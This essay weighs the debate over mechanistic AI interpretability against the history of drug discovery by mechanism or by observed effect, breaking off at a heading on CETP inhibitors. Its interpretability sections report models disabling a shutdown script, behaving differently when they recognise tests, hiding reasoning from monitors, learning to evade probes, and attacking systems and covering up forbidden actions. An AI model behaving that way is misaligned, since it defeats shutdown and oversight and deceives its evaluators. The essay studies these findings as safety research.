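Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more critical of mechanistic interpretability than Greenblatt, who still thought the field deserved some resources. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the approach suits clockwork better than it suits neural networks. They think AI researchers should study large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following individual molecules.

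Their argument from compression runs as follows:

1. A leading model's weights fill terabytes.
2. People can only work with a short explanation, ideally about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.
4. A usable explanation must therefore leave out a great deal, including the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones.

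A one-kilobyte paragraph is a billionth the size of a one-terabyte model, so nobody should expect it to explain the whole model, and few researchers are trying to write one. An explanation can be useful without fitting in one person's head at one time. Programmers, for example, maintain operating systems that no single person could hold in mind, because they can look up the part they need.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is that interpretability research has a poor track record. The best pictures of what activates a neuron in an image classifier looked convincing, but unselected ones often looked strange. In 2021, researchers found a neat pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, and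 its explanation got worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict was already too strong in May 2025, when engineers were using the research on outlier activations and attention sinks in standard software. The two could reply that these discoveries concerned large-scale patterns and did not depend on identifying circuits, which is mostly true. Their verdict is fair for circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but much less fair for the study of models' internals in general.

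Hendrycks and his co-author recommend representation engineering, which finds directions in activation space and uses them to monitor or steer a model. Hendrycks helped to develop this method, and their essay doesn't hold it to the standard they apply to mechanistic interpretability. In the AxBench comparison, prompting steered models much better than any method that adds a direction to the activations. They also argue that individual components can't matter much, because a model keeps most of its behaviour when engineers remove entire layers. The pruning experiments by Gromov and colleagues support this only in part, since performance on school mathematics fell as soon as any layers were removed.

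Saliency maps, one item on their list, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision, but a 2020 study found that some hardly change when researchers fill the network's layers with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain activity because they had tested thousands of points without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives.

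Running the same analysis on an untrained network is an easy first check. It can't show that an explanation is right, but it can reveal when the method produces plausible explanations even for a network that has learned nothing. A repair that beats a strong baseline is less vulnerable to this kind of error, although it may work for a different reason from the one its inventors give.

### Potts's defence and its concession

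Christopher Potts thinks the pessimists give up too early. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems. A researcher can indeed record every activation in a model and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. But people designed only the training procedure, so they can build a network and still know little about the method it learned.

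Potts also answers an objection based on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The objection is that if interpretability leads only to hand-crafted designs, scale will make them obsolete. Potts replies that insights can make scaling possible. For example, early transformers represented word order in a way that worked badly on long text, and researchers who studied the problem found schemes that helped make today's long inputs possible. This is a good answer to Sutton, but like much of Potts's list, it is evidence for interpretability only if any careful study of a model counts as interpretability.

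On safety, Potts concedes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here". Interpretability played no known part in OpenAI's repair of the sycophantic ChatGPT. Asked to stake a livelihood on a model's safety, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs attacking the model from outside, and would fund interpretability to prepare for when such tests stop working. Potts advises the field to produce more concrete improvements and to diversify away from safety. Potts wrote this in August 2025, before the audit of Claude's stray Russian answers, which could count as such a success.

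Potts's broader claim, that interpretability has shaped the rest of AI research, is partly testable. For *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2023. They also surveyed 138 researchers and read 556 papers to see how each used the work it cited. Researchers outside interpretability often cited interpretability work and said they relied on its findings and vocabulary. Many new methods were based directly on it. But the most influential papers from outside the field generally cited interpretability findings without being driven by them.

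Potts is right that people use the research, but the biggest advances mostly came from elsewhere, as the sceptics argue. The study provides little evidence about whether circuits are useful, because it counts all analysis of language models, including probes and behavioural tests, and ends before most research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which most of these critics consider out of reach. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the essay as a personal opinion. Gao gives two reasons for preferring this goal to quicker gains.

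The first is diagnosis. Programmers often look for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, which gives them a little information at a time and can mislead them. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, may reveal at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to offer the same advantage when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model is either honest or pretending to be.

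The second is durability, because engineers who know why a safety method works have some idea of when it will stop working. Those who found it by changing settings until the problem went away have no warning, which matters because future models may differ greatly from present ones. A commenter on the essay adds that simple detectors are inherently limited. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects a problem, they may teach the model to evade detection. Developers who understood the fault could correct its cause instead.

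Both reasons explain why full understanding would be valuable, but they don't show that it is achievable. As evidence that it is, Gao cites progress in simplifying circuits. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour of GPT-2 needed over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, in new models that it trained to have very few connections. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, and hopes for a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

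Gao also rejects the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with the values an explanation predicts, or ablate everything outside a circuit, and measure how far performance falls. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that the research is not working.

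In the comments, another researcher doubts that the goal is coherent, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if a person only has to answer one question at a time, hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn each answer, and ruling that out requires going through all the detail. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, it isn't clear what makes it more ambitious than practical research. This is a better version of the compression argument, because it still applies when a person can look up the details. The commenter still wants people to pursue the research, partly because it is more likely to carry over to very different models.

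### Are neurons readable after all?

The ambitious programme would be much easier if researchers could read neurons directly. Most gave up on this because a typical neuron seems to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they misread the original evidence, some of which he helped to produce.

Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found a neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4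 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

On this account, much of the apparent confusion comes from how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think it mixed unrelated things.

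Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on the choice of several thresholds, including how much attention to pay to weak activations. Shone and Dunlap partly support the hypothesis with a separate study, in which neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts at once. They also report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is closer to an engineering use.

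Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at every token. In an earlier technical paper, Goodfire had kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of one model's expert neurons and found that loss rose by 2.9 per cent, but it left untouched a part of the model that is always active. With that part included, the share was about 18 per cent. At the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

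| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This result doesn't refute Cammarata, because it counts neurons without checking what they mean. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90 per cent claim. The two results are compatible, since an engineer might be able to label each of 286,000 neurons correctly and still have no usable account of how they produce the next word. AI agents could examine the neurons instead, but then people would have to trust the agents' summary.

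testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's results and sets them beside the field's original aim, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Labels come from the texts on which researchers watched a neuron, so a label can be accurate there and fail in an unfamiliar situation. The BERT neuron whose pattern vanished on new data is a small example.

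### DeepMind's change of course

Two years after defending the field against Greenblatt, Nanda moved much closer to Greenblatt's position. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team, which had already made SAE research a lower priority, would now choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress by performance on a concrete task. This was much the same as Greenblatt's 2023 request for projects that did something useful and compared the result with other methods.

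The team still builds probes and steering vectors, studies puzzling behaviour in detail, and thinks SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. It expects researchers to try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting, and to invent new ones only when those fail. The essay says that this broader programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter.

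Without examining any activations, one team found an instruction that stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from disabling a shutdown script. The model was solving mathematics problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the script even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

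Google DeepMind gives disappointment as one of its reasons. In 2024 the team judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they copied activations using few features. It now thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. It learned more from testing on tasks such as detecting harmful intent. The error in the copies "shows no signs of going away", and when researchers ablate part of a model, the rest often compensates, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Much of a modern model's behaviour also happens over long chains of reasoning and tool use, which existing methods handle poorly.

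Another reason is that models now do things worth investigating, such as behaving differently when a situation looks like a test. The team also takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years, so it prefers research that produces useful results in that period.

DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepMind says the model's misalignment rate in tests was 0 per cent because it recognised the tests, and that a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts raised the rate to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The example supports the advice to try simple tools first. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had fixed its evaluation, because Anthropic's own analysis attributed only a small role to test awareness.

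One objection is that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, without a specific task or deadline. The DeepMind team accepts that this may be true and wants some researchers to keep working that way, but argues that too many already do because they enjoy it. The team tries to decide within about two weeks whether a line of research is promising. That seems short for fundamental research, although the team can extend it.

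### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic kept the older goal for longer. Its interpretability team had worked mainly on breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact, aiming for full understanding in the long term. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research, but on how models think and generalise, and at several levels of abstraction rather than only that of small components.

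Lindsey argues mainly that mechanistic understanding is needed. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may catch less in future, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own findings and an OpenAI report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why and explain it to the public.

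### Failure or urgency?

DeepMind cites both failure and urgency, while Lindsey puts urgency first. These stated reasons matter less than the tools the laboratories chose for urgent problems. An incident in which a model attacked outside systems would have been an ideal occasion to use full reverse-engineering if it had been close to working, but Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on behavioural experiments and the model's written reasoning. The Sonnet 4.5 auditors used steering, and DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading and prompting. The closest thing to a circuit was the Opus 4.6 audit's attribution graph for a single arithmetic answer.

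Full reverse-engineering wasn't ready when the laboratories needed it, but that doesn't show it is impossible. DeepMind says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. A team that expects human-level AI within a few years has good reason to leave a ten-year project, even one that is going well. If the team had twenty years, it might accept slow progress. Disappointment with the results is therefore hard to separate from urgency, since it depends on how long a team can wait.

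The two changes in direction are also not independent evidence against reverse-engineering. DeepMind used research by Lindsey's team as an example to follow a year before Lindsey announced new priorities, and the researchers read and comment on each other's drafts.

In a November 2026 survey led from Oxford, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research directions, each with its own trade-offs, and favour neither. They credit interpretability with changing how researchers think about what happens inside models, but find that its methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar data and are hard to apply to the largest models. They advise using interpretability as one safeguard among several and never as a guarantee. They consider better evaluation one of the most pressing open problems, including tests of whether a safety task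 could be done equally well without looking inside the model.

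## How drugs were discovered: by mechanism or by observed effect

Drug developers have argued for decades about a similar question, whether they need to know the mechanism of a disease to find a drug for it. Unlike interpretability researchers, they have a long list of finished products whose origins historians can trace. Several groups have worked out what share of those drugs came from knowledge of a disease mechanism, and their answers range from about a tenth to three-quarters.

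### From idea to approval

A new drug usually passes through six stages:

1. Research. Biologists study the disease and look for a molecule that seems to drive it, or for a sign of the disease that they can measure, such as seizures in mice.
2. Screening. Researchers test thousands of compounds for a wanted effect. The ones that show it are called hits.
3. Optimisation. Chemists alter the best hits to make them stronger, safer or easier for the body to absorb.
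4. Preclinical testing. Researchers give the most promising compounds to animals to see how the body handles them and whether they do harm.
5. Clinical trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group of people, Phase II looks for a benefit in patients, and Phase III measures that benefit in a much larger group.
6. Approval. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the evidence.

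*Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* (Boyd, Teng and Frei, 2021) reports that bringing a drug from preclinical work to market generally takes at least 10 to 12 years and costs over $2 billion, and that one or two of every 10,000 starting compounds reach approval.

Target-based and phenotypic discovery differ mainly in the first three stages. In target-based discovery, researchers test which compounds bind to the suspected molecule or change what it does. The molecule is usually a protein, and they often test compounds on a purified sample of it in a test tube. In phenotypic discovery, researchers test compounds on living cells, tissues or animals and keep the ones that produce the wanted change, whatever molecule is responsible.

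A target-based screen can test more compounds than a phenotypic screen, and researchers know from the start what a hit acts on, but the hit may do nothing in a living cell. A hit from a phenotypic screen works in a living system, but finding out why takes further research.

A target-based project also depends on more assumptions. Swinney (2014) lists three in *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays*: the effect in the laboratory must carry over to patients, the target must matter in the human disease, and the drug must act on the target in a way that produces the right response. Only the first applies to every project. Drugs from both routes then go through the same animal tests and clinical trials, so even a drug designed around a mechanism is approved on the basis of its observed effects.

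### Three histories

Imatinib is a clear case of target-based discovery. In 1960 researchers found an abnormal chromosome in the white blood cells of people with chronic myelogenous leukaemia, and in 1973 they learned that it forms when two chromosomes exchange material. By 1985 they knew that the exchange creates a faulty protein, BCR–ABL, and suspected that its enzyme activity makes the cells cancerous. Chemists then developed imatinib to block that enzyme.

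Daclatasvir, a drug for hepatitis C, came from a phenotypic screen. *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used a system in which the virus's genetic material copies itself, and looked for compounds that stopped the copying. Some of these compounds acted on NS5A, a viral protein with no known enzyme activity and so no obvious reaction to test compounds against. Drugs that target NS5A are now a key part of combinations that clear the virus in more than 90 per cent of patients. Identifying the target did not fully explain how daclatasvir works, since the drug is effective even with less than one molecule for every thousand copies of the protein.

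Lenalidomide, a blood cancer drug, was in use before researchers could explain how it worked. Doctors had seen that a related drug, thalidomide, helped people with leprosy and showed activity against the cancer multiple myeloma, so chemists made improved versions, including lenalidomide. Several years after lenalidomide was approved, researchers found that it attaches to cereblon, a protein in the cell's waste-disposal system, and redirects that system to destroy two proteins it would normally leave alone. Lenalidomide's sales exceeded $12 billion in 2020. Chemists are now using the explanation to try to design other drugs that mark chosen proteins for destruction.

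### The move to targets

Before the 1980s, most drug discovery was phenotypic, meaning that researchers chose compounds by their observed effects. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* gives the early example of Salvarsan, which Paul Ehrlich and colleagues found by testing 900 compounds on rabbits with syphilis. Salvarsan came into general use in 1910.

Gene cloning changed this in the 1980s by letting laboratories make large amounts of a chosen human protein and test compounds on it. During the 1990s, robots began screening huge collections of compounds, and X-ray images of proteins helped chemists see how a drug fitted its target. The human genome sequence of 2001 led researchers to expect thousands of new targets. Swinney writes that the hope was to make drug discovery more rational, closer to design and engineering. Some older researchers disagreed. George Hitchings, who shared the 1988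 Nobel Prize in medicine, defended untargeted testing in his Nobel lecture as "more fruitful than narrow targeting".

The expected surge in new drugs did not come. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) notes that annual approvals had stayed flat while costs rose exponentially. This made people ask whether the industry had chosen the wrong method, and in 2011 Swinney and Anthony published a count that seemed to show it had.

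### Four counts and their rules

Swinney and Anthony examined the 259 drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008, concentrating on 75 first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier approved drug did. Fifty were small molecules, which chemists can usually make into a pill, and 25 were biologics, which are antibodies and other proteins made in living cells. They assigned 28 of the small molecules to phenotypic screening, 17 to target-based work and 5 to other approaches, and put the biologics in a separate category.

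Eder and colleagues, at the drug company Novartis, published a rival count in 2014. It classes 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013 as target-based. They counted a biologic as target-based if a hypothesis about a target had guided its discovery, which was true of nearly all the biologics. They also defined phenotypic screening more narrowly, as testing a large number of mostly random compounds in a living system without a target in mind. Only 8 drugs met that definition. Another 25 were developed without a target hypothesis from compounds with known effects, an approach they call chemocentric. For example, varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, derives from cytisine, a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. The remaining two drugs fit none of these categories.

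McNamee and colleagues applied Swinney's categories to all 138 new drugs approved from 2010 to 2014, including those that follow an earlier drug with the same mechanism. They counted 64 target-based small molecules, 34 phenotypic drugs and 40 biologics.

*Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) gives the broadest count, based on a review of about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years. It attributes only 9.4 per cent of small-molecule drugs to target-based discovery. The blogger Derek Lowe, quoted in *Types is Types* (2023), gives the figures as 123 out of 1,144, or about 11 per cent. Sadri counts a drug as target-based only if researchers found it purely through tests on a target, and classes every other drug as phenotypic.

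### How the rules change the answer

The table recalculates the shares from the published numbers. Rows don't always add up to 100 per cent, because some drugs fit neither category.

| Drugs counted | Target-based | Phenotypic |
|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony, first-in-class small molecules | 17 of 50 (34%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| The same, adding biologics as target-based | 42 of 75 (56%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
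| Swinney and Anthony, all small molecules, including followers | 100 of 183 (55%) | 58 of 183 (32%) |
| Eder and colleagues, first-in-class, all drugs found without a target hypothesis treated as phenotypic | 78 of 113 (69%) | 33 of 113 (29%) |
| The same, without biologics | 45 of 79 (57%) | 32 of 79 (41%) |
| Eder and colleagues, drugs from known compounds kept separate | 78 of 113 (69%) | 8 of 113 (7%) |
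| McNamee and colleagues, small molecules and other non-biologics | 64 of 98 (65%) | 34 of 98 (35%) |
| The same, adding biologics as target-based | 104 of 138 (75%) | 34 of 138 (25%) |

Swinney and Anthony's result reverses when biologics are included. Phenotypic discovery leads target-based discovery by 56 to 34 per cent among small molecules, but target-based discovery leads by 56 to 37 per cent across all the drugs. People who cite the study often leave out this distinction. Vincent and colleagues, for example, write that a majority of first-in-class drugs from 1999 to 2008 came from discovery without a target hypothesis, which is true only of the small molecules.

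Biologics explain only part of the disagreement with Eder and colleagues. Even without biologics, target-based discovery leads in their count by 57 to 41 per cent. Their count also includes five more years, in which most first-in-class drugs were target-based.

The phenotypic share falls most, from 29 to 7 per cent, when drugs developed from known compounds are separated out. But this treats the two routes unequally, because 18 of the 45 target-based small molecules in the same paper also began with known compounds, such as ones already known to bind to the target or a similar protein. Removing these too leaves 27 target-based small molecules, against 7 from phenotypic screening (the eighth phenotypic drug is an antibody).

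The best rule depends on the question. A company deciding whether to build a phenotypic screening laboratory should look at the 8 drugs that came from such screens, although few companies ran such screens on a large scale when most of these projects began. If the question is whether knowledge of a mechanism guided the search, the 25 drugs from known compounds belong with those 8, since nobody used a target to find them. Biologics count as guided by mechanism, because a company normally has to choose a protein before making an antibody against it, and has to know which enzyme is missing before replacing it. By that standard, knowledge of a mechanism guided the discovery of about 69 per cent of first-in-class drugs from 1999 to 2013.

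Sadri's much lower figure comes partly from including drugs from decades when target-based discovery was hardly possible. Those older drugs can't explain the whole gap. Lowe reports that on Sadri's count target-based drugs haven't outnumbered phenotypic ones in any year, but McNamee and colleagues found almost twice as many target-based small molecules as phenotypic drugs over five recent years. Much of the gap must come from Sadri's requirement that a drug be "purely" target-based. Many drugs have both a target and an ancestor that someone first noticed for its effects, and Sadri counts all of these as phenotypic.

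Sadri also argues that even the drugs found through targets owe part of their benefit to effects on other molecules. Imatinib is one example. It blocks at least two enzymes besides BCR–ABL, and Vincent and colleagues say this probably contributes to its effect in several cancers. But researchers can find a drug by pursuing a hypothesis about its target even if the drug also helps in other ways, so Sadri's point is much more relevant to how completely they understood the drug than to how they found it.

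Including follower drugs also shifts the count toward target-based discovery. Of the 164 follower drugs in Swinney and Anthony's data, 83 were target-based and only 30 phenotypic. This is probably because once one drug has shown that acting on a target helps patients, other companies can search for better compounds with much less risk that the target is wrong. The first drug may have come from a phenotypic screen. Sirolimus, for instance, began as an antifungal compound. Research on how it works helped biologists discover the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth and is also the target of later drugs.

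### Drugs that fit both categories

Anyone counting drugs by how they were discovered has to put each one in a single category, but many have mixed histories. By Swinney's own account, the 28 drugs he classed as phenotypic were a broad group. Ten came from tests in animals, and one, an ointment made from green tea extract, did not come from a screen. Nitisinone, for a rare metabolic disease, started out as a weedkiller. For nine of the 28, the mechanism was still unknown.

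Other drug searches began with a target. The researchers who found cinacalcet, which treats overactive parathyroid glands, wanted to activate a particular calcium receptor. They tested compounds on cow parathyroid cells and measured the calcium inside them. Swinney classes the drug as phenotypic because the test used living cells, but the researchers chose that test because of what they knew about the receptor.

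The project that led to ezetimibe, a drug that lowers cholesterol, began with a chosen enzyme as its target. Chemists then noticed that their best compound lowered cholesterol in animals by some route other than that enzyme. Eder and colleagues therefore classify ezetimibe as discovered by observed effect, as does Swinney.

Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, is even harder to classify. Biologists knew which gene causes the disease and put versions of it into cells. They then looked for compounds that made the gene's protein, a salt channel, work better, without deciding in advance how a compound should do this. Vincent and colleagues present ivacaftor as a phenotypic success, but Eder and colleagues don't include it among the eight drugs they attribute to phenotypic screening. Both choices are defensible, because the biologists used their knowledge of the mechanism to decide what to put in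 the cells, then chose a compound by its observed effect.

### Delay

Swinney and Anthony found their result surprising because the industry had concentrated on targets during the years they studied, 1999 to 2008. But the drugs approved in that period came from much older projects. Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years between the first publication about a drug's target, concept or chemical family and the drug's approval. If that was typical, work on the drugs Swinney and Anthony studied began between about 1977 and 1986, when target-based discovery was only starting. Of the 33 drugs for which Eder and colleagues found no target hypothesis, 29 originated before 1985.

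Swinney and Anthony anticipated this objection. They compared the running totals for the two routes and saw no strong sign that target-based drugs were catching up. But ten years is a short time to see such a change when a typical drug takes 22. Eder and colleagues had 15 years of data and found no statistically significant trend either, although from 2003 target-based drugs outnumbered the rest in all but two years.

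The delay also depends on the starting point. McNamee and colleagues count from when publications about a target begin to grow exponentially, and find a median of 36 years to approval, much of it before any clinical trial. At that pace, a target whose publications began to grow this way in 2001, when the human genome sequence appeared, would lead to a drug in about 2037. The median is based only on successful drugs, so we can't tell from it how many targets never lead to one.

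### What the counts can and cannot show

Together, the counts show that drug discovery needs both routes. Researchers have repeatedly found valuable drugs without knowing how they worked, and target-based discovery has produced most recent drugs under every counting rule here except Sadri's and the one limited to first-in-class small molecules up to 2008. In *How medicines were discovered* (2025), Swinney now emphasizes that serendipity, knowledge, and trial and error all contribute.

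The balance between phenotypic and target-based discovery also differs between diseases. Swinney and Anthony's breakdown, reproduced in the Italian lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, lists seven phenotypic drugs and one target-based small molecule for disorders of the brain and nervous system. For cancer, it lists three phenotypic drugs, five target-based small molecules and eight biologics. Boyd and colleagues cite a later count in which 31 of 48 first-in-class cancer drugs were target-based, and 21 of those 31 blocked the same family of enzymes as imatinib. For rare diseases, Swinney reports 15 phenotypic first-in-class drugs, 12 target-based ones and 18 biologics from 1999 to 2012. Target-based discovery seems to do best where biologists can identify a specific faulty or missing molecule.

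The counts cannot show which route is more efficient, because they record successes but not attempts. If the 28 phenotypic drugs came from 200 projects and the 17 target-based ones from 1,000, the success rates would be 14 and 1.7 per cent. If the numbers of projects were swapped, the rates would be 2.8 and 8.5 per cent, and the target-based route would look more efficient. Nobody has published the actual numbers of projects for the industry as a whole.

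GlaxoSmithKline published the results of its search for new antibiotics. Between 1995 and 2001, it ran 67 large screens, each testing at least 260,000 compounds against a target chosen from bacterial genes. According to Boyd and colleagues, the screens produced five leads, and none reached clinical trials. A likely reason is that compounds that blocked a purified protein often couldn't get into living bacteria, or the bacteria pumped them out. The older method of testing soil microbes on live bacteria had also stopped working by then, because it kept finding the same antibiotics. Linezolid, which the FDA approved in 2000, was the first antibiotic with a new type of chemical structure since 1962. It traces back to random screening against bacterial diseases of plants. Swinney and Anthony count linezolid as a phenotypic success, but none of the counts include the 67 failed screens.

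## When knowing a disease mechanism helped and when it misled

GlaxoSmithKline's antibiotic screens failed before any of the compounds reached patients. Other projects failed much later, when a drug had its intended biological effect but patients were no better off, or died sooner. In nearly all the cases below, including the failures, researchers had a reasonable account of a mechanism. The cases differ mainly in how well anyone had tested whether acting on that mechanism would improve patients' health.

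### Imatinib

In 1990 George Daley and colleagues tested whether the faulty protein BCR–ABL causes chronic myelogenous leukaemia. They put its gene into the bone marrow of mice, some of which developed a very similar disease. There are few steps between the protein and the illness. BCR–ABL is an enzyme that is always switched on, and its activity makes blood cells multiply. Almost every patient has it. The drug imatinib blocks the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP, a molecule it needs to work.

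The IRIS trial, published in 2003, compared imatinib with the previous standard treatment in 1,106 newly diagnosed patients. After 18 months, 76 per cent of the imatinib group had no detectable cells with the abnormal chromosome in their bone marrow, compared with 15 per cent of the other group. About 83 per cent of the imatinib group were alive after ten years, but the trial can't cleanly compare survival because most patients in the other group switched to imatinib.

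Some of the best evidence that imatinib works through BCR–ABL came from patients in whom it stopped working. Many of their cancers had new mutations in BCR–ABL that kept the drug from binding. Such mutations would not have protected the cancer if the drug had worked mainly in some other way. Chemists later designed ponatinib to fit a mutated form of BCR–ABL that resisted all the earlier drugs.

Imatinib did much less for patients whose leukaemia had reached its final, aggressive stage. Many responded at first but relapsed within months, probably because their cells had by then acquired other mutations that drove the cancer alongside the mechanism imatinib blocks.

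### PCSK9 inhibitors

PCSK9 is a protein that causes liver cells to destroy their LDL receptors, which remove LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, from the blood. In 2003 Marianne Abifadel and colleagues found mutations in the PCSK9 gene in French families with very high cholesterol. The mutations turned out to make the protein more active. This suggested that blocking the protein with a drug would lower cholesterol, but nobody yet knew whether such a drug would prevent heart attacks or be safe.

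That evidence came from people with the opposite kind of mutation. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported on a 15-year American study of heart disease. Black participants with one disabled copy of the PCSK9 gene had 28 per cent less LDL and an 88 per cent lower risk of coronary heart disease. White participants with a milder variant had 15 per cent less LDL and a 47 per cent lower risk. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so diet or income is unlikely to explain these differences. Researchers also found a healthy woman with no working PCSK9, which suggested that blocking it would do little harm.

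Companies then made antibodies against the protein. In the FOURIER trial (2017), 27,564 people with heart or artery disease who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, received either one of these antibodies, evolocumab, or a placebo. Evolocumab lowered LDL by 59 per cent. Over about two years, 5.9 per cent of the treated group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, against 7.4 per cent of the placebo group, a difference of one person for every 67 treated.

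The drug lowered LDL about twice as much as the disabled gene did but prevented a much smaller share of disease. The main reason is probably that carriers of the mutation have low LDL from birth, while the trial patients started treatment after decades of damage. The genetics correctly predicted that the drug would help, but not how much.

### CAST and the trouble with surrogate endpoints

FOURIER needed tens of thousands of patients to detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Detecting the fall in LDL would have taken a few dozen patients and a few weeks. This is why researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

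In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can start a lethal rhythm, and several drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors were already prescribing them in the hope of preventing these deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug, then gave them either that drug or a placebo.

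The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on these drugs, 63 had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs suppress extra beats by slowing electrical signals in the heart. If heart muscle is scarred or gets too little blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the lethal rhythm the treatment was meant to prevent.

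A simple equation separates the two ways in which a surrogate can mislead:

$$\Delta_{\text{outcome}} = b \cdot \Delta_{\text{surrogate}} + u.$$

$b$ is how much the outcome changes when something changes the surrogate by one unit, and $u$ is everything the drug does to the outcome by other routes. A surrogate fails if $b$ is close to zero. This can happen even when the surrogate predicts the outcome well, because the two may share a cause. A surrogate also fails if $u$ is large and harmful. In CAST, the risk of death rose by 4.8 percentage points. If suppressing the beats did any good, the drugs' other effects must have added more than 4.8 points to the risk.

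Before FOURIER, researchers had good evidence on both $b$ and $u$ for LDL. Statins and some inherited mutations lower LDL through different mechanisms, and both reduce heart disease, so $b$ was clearly not zero. The healthy carriers gave some reason to think that $u$ was small for a drug against PCSK9.

### CETP inhibitors

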